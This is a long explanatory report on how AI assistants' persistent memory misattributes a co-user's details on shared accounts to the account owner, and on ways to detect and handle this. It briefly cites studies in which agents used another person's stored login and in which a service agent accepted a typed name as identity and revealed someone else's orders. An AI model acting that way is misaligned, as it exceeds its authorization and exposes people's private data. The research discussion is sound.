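# How AI assistants with long-term memory should handle shared accounts and misattributed behaviour

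## How an assistant's memory comes to describe the wrong person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used to start every conversation with no information from earlier ones. Since 2024 their developers have been adding persistent memory, which is information that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the assistant should give her vegetarian recipes in May without being reminded. The assistant combines many such details into a user model, which is everything it takes to be true of its user, whether written down as memories or held implicitly in the network's internal state.

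A user model describes one person, but several people often use the same account. Families share logins and friends split subscriptions. Even people who never share a password ask questions for friends and paste in text that others wrote. The account owner is the person the account is for and whom its memories are supposed to describe. A co-user is anyone else who uses the account, with or without permission. Misattribution means recording or using a fact, preference or action as one person's when it belongs to another.

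Suppose Ana's father borrows her laptop one evening and uses her account to ask an assistant about his insulin. He has diabetes and has not told her. A few weeks later, Ana asks for a birthday cake recipe, and the assistant offers one without sugar, adding that it will be easier to fit around her insulin. The assistant has mistaken Ana for a diabetic. This mistake does little harm in a cake recipe, but it could do a lot if she asked why she felt faint after a run. Ana also learns from the remark that her father is ill, because she knows she takes no insulin and remembers that he borrowed her laptop.

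### The memory cycle

In the main products, the assistant carries text from one conversation to another in four steps. It reads a conversation, saves some of it as memories, merges these into a profile, and later retrieves parts of the profile and gives them to the model in a new conversation.

Besides the current chat, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. An inbox is mostly other people's writing, so some of this material comes from people who have never used the account.

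Then the assistant chooses what to keep. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its current memory system, describes the first version, from April 2024, as relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip. Newer designs don't need such cues. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics by itself during the conversation, which can include the people and places in the user's life.

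A typical memory is a short sentence with "User" as its subject. The father's question becomes something like "User takes insulin before dinner", and this step is the first to assume one person per account. The only evidence is that the message came through Ana's account, but the word "User" turns the memory into a claim about Ana. An owner label, the part of a stored memory that names the person it concerns, could distinguish that person from the account holder. The wording of a memory can affect what an assistant does as well as what it says. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), an experiment on agents with a memory shared among several users, found that the agents used another person's login mainly when the current user had none on file and the memory described the other person's login as the user's own.

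The next step is merging, which ChatGPT does through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The process synthesises one memory state from many past conversations and revises old entries, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In Ana's case, this step combines one evening of her father's chats with several years of her own. The original conversation may have held hints that somebody else was typing, such as an unfamiliar style or a mention of being retired, but these are lost when the conversation is reduced to a profile line about managing diabetes.

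Some evidence suggests that this kind of rewriting loses information. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that draw lessons from earlier tasks. Agents that could choose to keep, delete or consolidate their records kept the original episodes by default, and they did better than agents forced to consolidate. Those memories were about how to solve puzzles, so the result applies to facts about people only by analogy. Still, an assistant that has deleted the original episode can't use it to check the summary.

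Stored memories return to the model in later chats. ChatGPT now looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, and OpenAI says it may also use the name on the account. An older version shows what such context can look like. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a Half Moon Bay sign in it. He then got ChatGPT to print the summary it received at the start of each new chat. One entry placed the user in Half Moon Bay, California. Another recorded that the user had not indicated a preferred name, "but the name on their account is Simon Willison". OpenAI has since rebuilt the system, but the entry about the name clearly reflects an assumption that the user is the account holder. If someone else had used Willison's account, the model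 would still have received his name and town.

The mistake can affect both what the model remembers about Ana and what it tells someone else using her account. When her father borrowed the account that evening, the model had access to her profile while answering him and could have told him things about her.

The stated aims of these systems do not include checking that a memory concerns the right person. OpenAI evaluates memory on carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current over time. By those criteria, Ana's sugar-free cake is a success, since the assistant recalled an earlier conversation and respected a dietary constraint.

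### Four kinds of error

Misattribution happens in at least four ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

Sometimes another person is typing. Ana's father writes sincerely in the first person, and everything he says is true of him. Google has seen a version of this in its own testing. In January 2026 the company launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. The accompanying paper, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), lists "Mistaking another person's preferences for your own" among the known problems and gives shared household accounts on services like YouTube as one cause.

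The owner may also be asking for someone else. If Ana had known about the diabetes, she might have typed the insulin question herself on her father's behalf, and the assistant could have stored the same false memory. In Venkatachary's example, Gemini might suggest more concerts nearby because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets, when the user had bought them as a birthday present for a brother.

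Attributing behaviour to the right person is much easier when the account owner mentions the other person. *HabitusMem* (2026) tested this with ten pairs of conversations that differ in one turn. In one version the user picks up jasmine tea and loves it; in the other the tea is a birthday gift for a sister. Both of the memory writers tested correctly recorded a gift for the sister in all ten gift conversations. The test was small, but it suggests that current systems can record such behaviour correctly when the user states its purpose. Receipts don't include that information, and many questions don't either, because people seldom explain who a search is for.

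A third source of error is material that the owner supplies but did not write, or did not mean as a statement about herself. Ana pastes in a message from a cousin who hates living in the city and asks how to reply, and the assistant stores that the user wants to move to the countryside. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, after which ChatGPT stored a name for the user, presumably taken from the file. The name was probably right, since the participant wrote of "my experience", but people also draft letters in the first person for friends, and in that case ChatGPT would have stored the friend's name as the user's. Another participant asked for a more interesting occupation than travel writer for a named person. ChatGPT stored the new job, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, as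 a memory, although the person looks very much like an invented character.

Finally, an assistant can start from a true observation and wrongly infer something the user never said. Google's launch notice, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for a son who, the notice implies, plays. Venkatachary gives the example of Gemini recommending the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day. In the donated ChatGPT data, a request for "bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana".

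The golf photos and the concert tickets both involve doing something for a relative, but they need different fixes. Adding the label "for brother" corrects the error about the tickets. A similar label would not correct the error about golf, because "often at golf courses" is already true of the right person and the mistake is in what the assistant inferred from it. Knowing for certain who is typing would not correct that mistake either.

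### Who shares an account

The best description of account sharing so far comes from a South Korean study, *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 245 people who share accounts for AI services, mostly ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. Of the survey respondents, 45% shared with family members, 26% with friends, 23% with coworkers and 8% with strangers. About one in five did not know exactly how many people were using the account.

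These percentages describe only people who share. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and online university communities, asked participants to recruit others, and removed nine respondents who turned out not to share. They call the sample "exploratory rather than representative". The percentages therefore cannot show how common sharing is in the population, or give designers the likelihood that a given ChatGPT account has a second user, which would be useful to them.

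The study describes the sharing arrangements and sorts them by whether the account holder also uses the account and whether the users split the cost.

- In owned-casual sharing the owner uses the account and lets family or friends in for free. Groups ran from two to four people. This is the closest match to Ana and her father.
- In owned-split sharing the owner uses the account and the others chip in, often through a group chat where someone posts what each person owes.
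- Ownerless-casual sharing is mostly a workplace habit. A company pays for one subscription, and anything from a team of five to a department of thirty logs in.
- Ownerless-split sharing goes through an intermediary platform that matches strangers, usually three to six of them, and sends each the login details.

The two ownerless account types are awkward for any memory system because there is no right person for the profile to describe. Thirty people sharing a department's login, for example, are unlikely to have the same favourite band. The system can attribute behaviour correctly in Ana's case by working out which messages are hers, but on a company login it may have to give up on keeping a single profile.

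Some co-users try to keep themselves apart by working in separate project folders. Whether this also separates their memories depends on the settings. ChatGPT has offered project-only memory since August 2025, as Willison notes, while in Claude an ordinary chat can draw on what a project has stored unless the user switches this off. Others change how they write their prompts. One interviewee noticed that a mathematician on the same account opened his prompts by introducing himself. The interviewee started doing the same, giving his name and his degree in interface design so that "personalization could work for me as well". This makes sense within one conversation, but it leaves a profile meant to describe one user with introductions from two different people.

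Co-users also read one another's conversations. Of the 36 interviewees, 30 admitted to opening other people's chats, often despite an understanding that nobody would. That count is more likely too low than too high, since Song and colleagues warn that people may underreport on sensitive topics. One woman learned from the shared chats that her brother had gastroenteritis, and found it useful to know. Another interviewee came across feelings that her child had written down after a scolding, and wished she had not seen them. Both had to open a conversation to learn these things. With persistent memory, a user can learn them without opening anyone's chats, as Ana did when she asked about cake and learned of her father's illness.

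### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

A study by Dash and colleagues gives some idea of how much an assistant might pick up when someone borrows an account for a single evening. They analysed the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their data under the EU's data protection law and donated it for research. ChatGPT had created a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of these users.

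The system created 96% of these memories without an explicit request. The researchers searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that" and found them in only 84 cases. A keyword search will miss some unusually worded requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the result much. The donated data differ from OpenAI's own account of the early system, with its strong cues, which suggests that the system mostly saved memories when told to. Ana's father need not ask the assistant to remember anything, and he may well not know that it can.

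Of the memories, 52% contained psychological information, most often about what the person wanted. One recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times". Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT would not remember sensitive details unless asked. A language model did the labelling. Its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% of the time for legally defined personal data, so the health figure is approximate.

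Companies have since set some limits on how their assistants handle health information. Anthropic says Claude does not store health topics by default, and Woodward writes that Gemini is meant to avoid making proactive assumptions about them. OpenAI cautions that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. A health filter that worked perfectly would keep the word "insulin" out of Ana's profile, but it would probably let through "User prefers low-sugar dinners", which is just as wrong about Ana and nearly as revealing about her father.

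### Why a faithful record can still be wrong about Ana

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded in user context", which they reasonably take as a sign that memory represents conversations faithfully. But this result provides very little evidence about whether the memories describe the right person.

The 84% figure measures word overlap. For each memory, the researchers computed the fraction of its tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appear in the user's text. The figure is therefore best read as an average, with about 84% of a memory's words appearing somewhere in that text. The researchers also had a language model rate how well the text supported each memory, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). Both scores depend on how much text counts as context.

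| Text compared with the memory | Average word overlap | Average support rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% | 3.4 |
| That message and earlier ones in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memories already made in that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The user's full history, including earlier memories | 84% | 4.25 |

A memory from the father's evening gets close to full marks on both scales, even though it is false of Ana. The father types, "I take insulin before dinner. Should I skip it if I'm not eating?", and the assistant stores "User takes insulin before dinner". Nearly every word of the memory is in the message, and any competent judge would rate it as directly stated.

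Grounding checks whether a memory matches the text it came from, so it doesn't catch mistakes about whose text it is. If someone other than the account holder wrote a message, a more faithful summary only records the wrong person's details more accurately. The same problem arises when a user asks a question on someone else's behalf or pastes in another person's message.

A false memory may even look better supported over time. The 84% comes from the widest comparison, which counts memories that ChatGPT generated earlier as part of the user's context. Dash and colleagues observe that old memories may influence new ones. If "User takes insulin" leads to "User is managing diabetes through diet", the earlier entry helps support the later one, even though both come from what the father typed in one evening.

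A low score also doesn't reliably show that a memory describes the wrong person. The judge gave the name taken from the uploaded file the lowest possible rating because it could not see the file, but the name was probably correct. The ratings are useful for identifying inferences that go beyond the evidence. The judge marked "User likes Nirvana" as weakly supported, and on the full history it put 5% of memories in that class and another 4% in the one below.

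Counting how many of the 2,050 memories concern someone other than the account owner would require knowing who wrote each message and on whose behalf, which transcripts do not record. The participants could have supplied at least some of this information by reviewing the memories in their accounts and identifying those that came from a parent, a friend or a pasted email. However, the grounding measures only compare text with text, and none of them uses input from the participants.

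## How to tell that someone else is using the account

When Ana's father types his question about insulin, the assistant receives only the text and the account it came from. It needs evidence to work out that the writer may not be Ana. A separate sign-in, or a statement such as "this is Ana's dad", is nearly conclusive. A voice, an unfamiliar device or an unusual hour is weaker evidence. Clues in the text itself, such as a fact that doesn't fit, a new topic or a different way of writing, are the weakest.

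The assistant can raise a false alarm by treating the account owner as someone else, or it can miss a different user by treating them as the owner. An assistant that grows suspicious at every odd message will notice when Ana's father is using her account, but it will also repeatedly doubt Ana's identity.

All of this evidence concerns who is typing, so none of it helps when Ana herself asks a question on her father's behalf.

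### Sign-ins and statements

If each person has their own login, or picks a profile from a menu before starting, the assistant hardly has to guess who is using it. This takes little away from privacy, because the system needs only an identifier for each person. But people skip this step. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues, 2012) observed that film services avoid separate accounts because users find login screens a nuisance, especially on a television. Sharing continued even where a service offered secondary accounts, which sometimes had fewer features. Some households may also prefer to share because a single account hides who lives there.

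A sign-in shows who opened the session, but someone else may be typing now. Ana, for example, was signed in when her father borrowed the laptop. A sign-in under another person's name is therefore strong evidence that the owner isn't typing, while one under the owner's name is much weaker evidence that the owner is. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts several murders in which the killer wrote from the victim's phone or email. One killer, Jamie Starbuck, emailed his dead wife's family and friends in her name for almost three years.

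An explicit statement intrudes even less on privacy, because the speaker chooses to make it. Some co-users already introduce themselves, as one of Song and colleagues' interviewees did. But "I'm Ana's dad" might also come from a short story or a pasted email. It can also go out of date, because Ana probably won't announce the change if she takes her laptop back and continues the same chat.

People can also lie about who they are. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a paper on simulating customers to test service agents, lists a failure in which an agent accepts an improper change of identity and reveals another person's account details. In one retail conversation, a customer types a name and an email address, and the agent treats this as authentication and reads out the orders on the account, although anyone who knew the email address could have done the same.

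How much proof a statement needs depends on what the speaker could access if the assistant believed it. The assistant can believe someone who says "I'm not Ana", because they gain nothing by saying so. But someone who says "I'm Ana" may be asking for the assistant's memories of her, and a typed name is poor proof of identity.

### Voice

Comparing voices can help a voice assistant tell who is speaking. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) describes the Adaptive Friend Agent, a voice assistant for homes and care facilities where several people share one device. A neural network turns each clip of speech into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for clips of the same voice. The system compares the new embedding with stored ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. If it finds a match, it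 loads that person's profile and past conversations; otherwise, it creates a new user.

The test of this step used five synthetic voices from a text-to-speech program. The system was given five clips of each voice to learn from and ten more to identify, and it got all 50 right. The test was easy because it left out difficulties of real speech, such as a voice changed by a cold or two sisters who sound alike. It was also small enough that a system with a 5% error rate would get all 50 right about one time in thirteen. The paper leaves natural speech to future work.

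Al-Ratrout and colleagues then measured whether the replies suited the right person. They had 15 pairs of invented users take turns asking questions, which gave 300 replies. For each reply, they computed how similar its meaning was to each user's profile. They then subtracted a reference answer's similarity to that profile, because an answer about cooking will resemble a cook's profile no matter who asked. A reply counted as correctly attributed if the remaining similarity was higher for the user who had asked than for the other user, so guessing would score 50%.

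When the assistant pooled the users' conversations, it scored 35.7%. One rock fan who asked about clothes got a reply about pastel hair colours, taken from the other user's chat about dyeing her hair for Easter. When the system sent each question to the correct profile, the score rose to 60.3% with a fixed profile and 61.3% with one that it updated after every turn. So about 39% of replies still failed the measure even when the system identified the user correctly.

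The 39% figure probably arose because many replies were too generic to lean towards either person, so small random differences decided the score. The average lean towards the right person was only 0.020 on the similarity scale. The figure doesn't show that the assistant confused the two people, because after correct routing the prompt no longer contained the other user's profile or history. Two human raters saw a clearer benefit, scoring personalisation at 3.70 out of 5 with routing and 2.32 without.

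Identifying the speaker therefore keeps one person's details out of another's answers, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant uses the right profile well. It helps least when the assistant has just recognised a co-user as new, because that person has no profile yet. When users started without a profile, attribution had reached only 41% after 20 turns.

Storing voice embeddings poses a considerable privacy risk because they are biometric data. The rule for unmatched voices would create a database entry even for a visitor who asks about the weather. The paper says that real deployments will need consent from everyone involved.

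### Devices and hours

A text assistant can't compare voices, but its developer can usually see the device, network address and time of each message. Suppose Ana always writes from the same phone and laptop, and a message arrives from an unknown tablet in another city. A friend may be using her password, or Ana may have bought a tablet and gone on holiday. This evidence is most useful when friends share a subscription from separate homes, and it doesn't help when a father picks up his daughter's laptop.

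Researchers who study chatbot users often have only device data to tell them apart. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines whether AI companies could recognise people from their prompts. In its largest dataset, it treats each combination of a scrambled network address with browser and language settings as one person. The paper notes that somebody with two devices will count as two people. The reverse problem matters more for shared accounts, since two people who share a laptop will count as one. Data labelled this way can't show how well a method detects co-users, because they are already labelled as the same person.

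The time a message is sent is weaker evidence of who wrote it than the device it came from. A message at 4 a.m. may come from a co-user in another time zone or from an owner who can't sleep. To learn each person's usual hours, the assistant would also have to keep a record of when members of the household are awake and at home.

### Facts that don't fit

Some facts about a person, such as year of birth or first language, hardly ever change. If Ana's profile gives her age as 32 and a message begins "at 67, should I", the assistant has good reason to think somebody else is typing or Ana is quoting someone. The assistant can check for such mismatches using the data already in the user model.

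Comparing new statements with the user model can mislead if the model is wrong. If the assistant had first stored the father's age as Ana's, Ana would look like the intruder the next time she mentioned her own age. Many apparent conflicts are also ordinary changes, such as a new job. The Adaptive Friend Agent replaces an old profile entry whenever new information contradicts it. That is sensible when only one person uses the account, but if someone else is talking, the system overwrites the owner's fact and loses the evidence that anything was wrong.

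"I take insulin before dinner" doesn't contradict anything in Ana's profile, because the profile doesn't say that she isn't diabetic. Checking for contradictions would therefore miss the example at the start of this report, unless her father also mentioned his age or his retirement.

### Topic, and what film ratings showed

A new topic is weak evidence that someone else is using the account, because people ask assistants about almost anything. Older research on film recommendations gives some idea of how weak this evidence is.

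Zhang and colleagues asked whether ratings alone could reveal that several people shared an account. They described each film by a list of numbers, *v*, which they learned from the ratings of a large population. They then assumed that one person's ratings follow a simple rule:

rating = *u* · *v* + *z* + noise

Here *u* is how much the person cares about each feature of a film, and *z* is how generously they rate. If you plot the films' features together with one person's ratings, the points lie close to a flat surface. Two people's ratings lie close to two different surfaces. Mathematicians call this arrangement a union of linear subspaces.

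One method for detecting sharing starts by randomly dividing the account's ratings between two imagined people. It fits a rule to each person's ratings, reassigns each rating to the person whose rule predicts it better, and repeats these two steps. The account is probably shared if two rules fit the ratings much better than one.

The researchers tested this on single-person accounts and 272 real two-person households, merging each household's ratings into one account. If you picked one shared and one single account at random, the method would rank the shared one as more suspicious 77% of the time. On artificial households, made by pairing Netflix users at random, the figure was 98%. The method failed where two users had similar tastes, and people who live together probably have more similar tastes than strangers. Tests on randomly paired users are therefore likely to overstate how well a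 detector will work in a family.

Simpler methods that mostly grouped films by type did much worse at detecting shared accounts. On the real households they scored 61% and 45%, where guessing gives 50%. But they did about as well as the best method at dividing the ratings on an account already known to have two users. Topic can help to sort messages between known co-users, but it is weak evidence of whether there is a second user.

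Later methods also used the time of activity. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared Account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes one that assumes different people use a service at different times and separates them by their interests in each period. The paper's own system, tested on smart-TV logs, looks for "user roles" such as parents and children instead of individuals, because roles are fewer and easier to tell apart.

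Some of this carries over to conversation. A designer can ask whether an account's history makes more sense as the record of one person or of two, and a company login with thirty users might well stand out. But a rating expresses the rater's own opinion, whereas a message may be about a friend or an invented character. The Netflix accounts that Zhang and colleagues searched for co-users had more than 500 ratings each, while Ana's father wrote for one evening. A film service that doesn't know who is watching can offer half its suggestions for each person, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, but an assistant usually has to give one answer.

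### Writing style

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. On a shared account, it would mean comparing tonight's messages with Ana's earlier ones. Forensic linguists have used such comparisons successfully. In one case, Starbuck copied his wife's habit of using semicolons when impersonating her, but the linguists noticed that he used them in a different grammatical role. They had years of emails to work with, but an assistant may have only two sentences.

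Authors are much easier to tell apart in longer texts. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on texts by more than 150,000 people in ten languages. The best equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts different authors as often as it wrongly rejects the same author, was 10.4% on texts of up to ten tokens and 4.8% on texts of more than 500. Telling Ana from her father is probably harder, because *AuthBench* drew its different-author pairs from the whole collection, and many of them would also differ in language or genre.

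Tests that keep the language and the type of text fixed give weaker results. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) used posts from a German fan-fiction site and drew the two texts in each matching pair from different discussion threads, to make a shared topic less of a clue. The best model scored an F1 of 0.78 on forum posts. F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches that the model finds. Half the pairs in this test were true matches, so always answering "same author" would have scored 0.67. On English tweets the best F1 was 0.90. The forum texts averaged 173 words, longer than many messages to a chatbot.

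Topic also accounts for some of what looks like recognition of style. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested methods for telling whether neighbouring paragraphs of Reddit text had the same author. This resembles detecting that a different person has started typing in a chat. Their best method scored 78% and 84% on the two sets where topic could help, but about 68% on the two sets with the strictest control of topic. They also tried two methods that prompted a 24-billion-parameter language model for a judgement, and the better of these scored about 54% on the strictly controlled sets.

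An account owner writes in several genres, from recipe questions to cover letters. *GerAV* (2026), a benchmark of German texts, found that scores averaged 0.06 lower when the texts came from different domains. Training on mixed material removed the gap but made the models worse on texts from a single domain.

Chatbots also make it harder to tell people apart by their writing. *PromptPrint* (2026), which tries to recognise 1,034 people by their prompts, uses only the first message of each conversation because users start to copy the model's vocabulary in later ones. If Ana and her father both do this, their writing will become more alike over an evening. AI editing might cause the opposite problem by making the owner look like a stranger. When Zeng and Nini asked GPT-4o to imitate particular people's emails, texts and tweets, established verification methods mostly rejected the results. That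 is reassuring about impostors, but the same methods might also reject an owner's email that an AI has polished, which the study did not test.

There seems to be no published test of whether a language model can detect, without being told, that a different person has started using an account. A related experiment suggests that a model could not do this reliably from writing style alone. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell if a given author had written a news article. The model scored an F1 of 0.50 when it compared the texts directly, and between 0.62 and 0.65 when it also received measurements such as sentence length and vocabulary. This task was probably easier than detecting a new user in a chat, because news articles contain far more text than most chats and the model was told to judge authorship.

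### How often an alert is right

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms on an account that co-users rarely touch. Take some invented numbers. Out of 1,000 sessions on Ana's account, a co-user is typing in 20, or 2%. A detector catches 90% of these, which makes 18 correct alerts. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the 980 sessions that are really Ana's, which makes 49. The chance that an alert is right is

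18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

On an account where co-users make up 40% of sessions, the same detector catches 360 of the 400 co-user sessions in every 1,000 and raises 30 false alarms in the other 600, so about 92% of its alerts (360 of 390) are right. However, the lack of an alert is weaker evidence that the owner is using this account. Of the 610 sessions without an alert, 40 are co-user sessions, compared with 2 of 933 on Ana's account.

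An alert should therefore count for more on some accounts than on others, so a designer needs to estimate how often the person using each account changes. Song and colleagues' survey of sharers can't provide that estimate, and film ratings didn't settle the question for Netflix either. Among about 54,000 heavy users, Zhang and colleagues classed about 17,600 accounts as shared under one criterion and 4,072 under a stricter one. The account's own history may be a better starting point, because a later alert is more believable if a second person has introduced themselves there before.

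The same calculation shows what the AuthBench error rates would mean on an account like Ana's.

| Length of text | Best equal error rate | Share of alerts that would be right if 2% of sessions are a co-user's |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 10.4% | 15% |
| 11–100 tokens | 7.8% | 19% |
| 101–500 tokens | 6.0% | 24% |
| More than 500 tokens | 4.8% | 29% |

The real shares are likely to be lower, because members of one household are probably harder to tell apart than authors from the whole collection.

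Combining several kinds of evidence helps if they are independent. In the first example, the alert multiplies the odds of a co-user by 18 (90% divided by 5%), from 1:49 to 18:49. Suppose the message also comes from an unknown device, which is five times as likely with a co-user as with Ana. The odds become 90:49, a probability of about 65%. But clues often share a cause. If Ana is on holiday, she may write from a borrowed tablet, at odd hours, about ferries. An assistant that treats these as three independent clues will be far too sure that she is someone else.

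A language model may weigh these clues badly. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a remark in a shared virtual room was meant for them. On a set of ambiguous remarks, one model was right 55% of the time. When it was also told which way the speaker was facing, and the speaker was facing the wrong listener, it was right only 9% of the time. Warning it that the direction could mislead helped only modestly. These were fairly small models doing a different task, but a developer who adds "unfamiliar device" to a prompt should check that the model doesn't rely on that clue alone.

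### A new person or a changed owner

Many of the changes that suggest someone else is using an account can also come from its owner. An owner who falls ill may write shorter messages, at night, about symptoms they have never mentioned. A new job can bring a new laptop, new hours and new vocabulary in the same week. People particularly need an assistant that remembers them at these times, so false alarms would be most frequent when they do the most harm.

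For many users, a change of language is weak evidence that someone else is using the account. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), people talking to a chatbot switched between English and Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole, within one conversation. But the study of prompt anonymity left out non-English data partly because the language made the people writing the prompts trivially easy to identify. Writing in Papiamentu can identify one person among thousands of English speakers, but it doesn't help distinguish two family members who both speak it.

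Writing style also changes, though more slowly. In Kiefer and colleagues' tests on reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart, and much of the decline came soon after the first year. They warn that comparing style to a fingerprint can mislead. An assistant that never updated its record of Ana's style would raise more false alarms over the years, but one that updated it after every session would gradually mix in her father's style.

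A message may come from someone else if it assumes a history that doesn't fit the earlier chats. For example, Ana's father might use her account to ask about his insulin. If Ana had just learned that she had diabetes, she would probably mention the diagnosis or ask what insulin does. Her father writes like someone who has taken it for years, and nothing in Ana's earlier chats fits that. If the message also mentions Ana's sister by name or continues last week's project, that suggests that Ana wrote it. Another clue is whether the change lasts, since a new job would keep affecting Ana's messages, while those from someone borrowing her laptop would stop once they returned it. These clues are plausible but untested, and an assistant that has to answer now can't wait to see whether a change lasts.

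### Is this profiling?

Recognising people by how they write is a kind of profiling. The assistant needs a stored description of Ana's style to notice that someone else is writing, and one of her father's style to recognise him next time. He never opened an account, so he has no settings page where he could delete that description, which could also help someone identify him where he writes anonymously. Zhang and Zhang's system listed 20 candidates for who wrote a news article. The list included the right person 1.2% of the time without stored profiles, and 78.1% of the time with a database of authors and samples of their writing.

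Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that a company could also use knowledge of who lives in a household to target advertising. A feature that a developer builds to protect Ana's father from her profile could therefore give the company a profile of him.

An assistant can do much of this detection without recognising anyone. Sign-ins and explicit statements need no record of how people write or sound, and a check against stable facts uses only what the assistant already holds about the owner. A button marked "someone else is using this" would need even less information, since a guest could press it without giving a name.

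This reply doesn't help when the father borrows the laptop and says nothing. A developer could limit the intrusion by comparing his messages only with Ana's style and discarding the result when the session ends, so that no profile of him remains. But if a style-based alert is right perhaps one time in five on an account like hers, keeping a style profile of every owner is hard to justify. Making it easy for guests to identify themselves would take fewer resources and be less intrusive, though it would miss some of them.

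## What to do when it is unclear who is asking

An alert on an account like Ana's may mean only a 27% chance that someone else is typing, so a reply that treats the user as an intruder will usually be wrong. The assistant can take some precautions that Ana would barely notice, and keep the intrusive ones for requests where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Six possible responses

The table lists the main options from least to most intrusive. A held memory is a possible memory that the assistant keeps out of the user model until it is clear who the memory is about.

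| Response | What it prevents | What it costs Ana if she is typing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual | Nothing | Nothing |
| Answer without personal memories | Revealing her details to a co-user | A more generic answer |
| Answer, but hold new memories | Storing a co-user's details as hers | She may have to repeat herself later |
| Ask a neutral question | A wrong guess, if the reply is honest | An interruption |
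| Offer a guest mode | Using or adding to her memories for the whole session | An interruption, and no personalisation if she accepts |
| Require a fresh sign-in | A co-user seeing or doing something sensitive | A delay |

The second and third responses protect against different mistakes, so the assistant will often need both. Holding Ana's father's insulin question keeps it out of her profile but doesn't stop the assistant from telling him about her. To prevent that, the system has to leave her memories out of the model's input, because a memory can shape an answer even when the model follows an instruction not to mention it. The sugar-free cake recipe would have hinted at the father's illness even if the assistant never used the word "insulin".

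In guest mode, the assistant neither uses the owner's memories nor adds to them. It should also keep the chat out of Ana's history, where she could otherwise read her father's question. Ana might want this mode herself when she asks something for a friend, so choosing it doesn't have to reveal who is asking.

A fresh sign-in means proving who you are again while the account is already open. If the whole family knows the password, typing it shows only that one of them is there, so a fingerprint or a code sent to Ana's phone is better. For people who think someone else has used their account, OpenAI recommends changing the password, which ends all current sessions within 30 minutes. That works against a stranger, but it would also lock out a father who had permission, and it wouldn't remove anything his chats had added to Ana's memories.

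### How sure the assistant needs to be

Answering a question usually requires the least certainty about who is asking, because most answers are the same for everyone. When the answer does depend on the listener, the assistant can often find a reply that suits everyone who might be there. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI prefers the reply that some people believe in it and some don't, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening.

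If a safe answer depends on a personal fact, the assistant can ask for that fact instead of asking who the person is. For example, whether someone should skip insulin when they miss dinner depends on which kind they take. The assistant needs to ask which kind, regardless of whether Ana or her father is typing, and the reply will be more reliable than anything in the profile.

An assistant needs to be more certain of who is asking when it saves a memory than when it answers, because a false memory can affect its advice for years. It can wait to save a detail, and if it learns next week that the detail was Ana's, it can still add it to memory then.

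Disclosure is harder to put right, because Ana's father can't unlearn what he has read. The more sensitive a memory is, the surer the assistant needs to be of who is asking before revealing it. Ana is unlikely to be embarrassed if her father learns that she prefers metric units, but she might be if he learns that she asked about a pregnancy test.

Actions also vary in how much damage they can do. Drafting an email for a co-user does none, but sending it may do a lot. Deleting files, spending money and sending messages in Ana's name justify a fresh sign-in when there is real doubt about who is asking.

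### When to store, hold or ask

A designer can make these judgements explicit by scoring how harmful each mistake would be. The scores below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose the message on Ana's account is about liking jazz. Storing a co-user's taste as Ana's costs 10, because it would spoil recommendations for a long time. Losing a true memory costs 1, because she can mention jazz again. With a 27% chance of a co-user, the average costs are:

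- storing: 0.27 × 10 = 2.7
- holding: 0.73 × 1 = 0.73

So the assistant should hold the memory, even though it probably is Ana's. In general, if *p* is the chance of a co-user, *W* the cost of a wrong memory and *L* the cost of a lost one, holding is cheaper when

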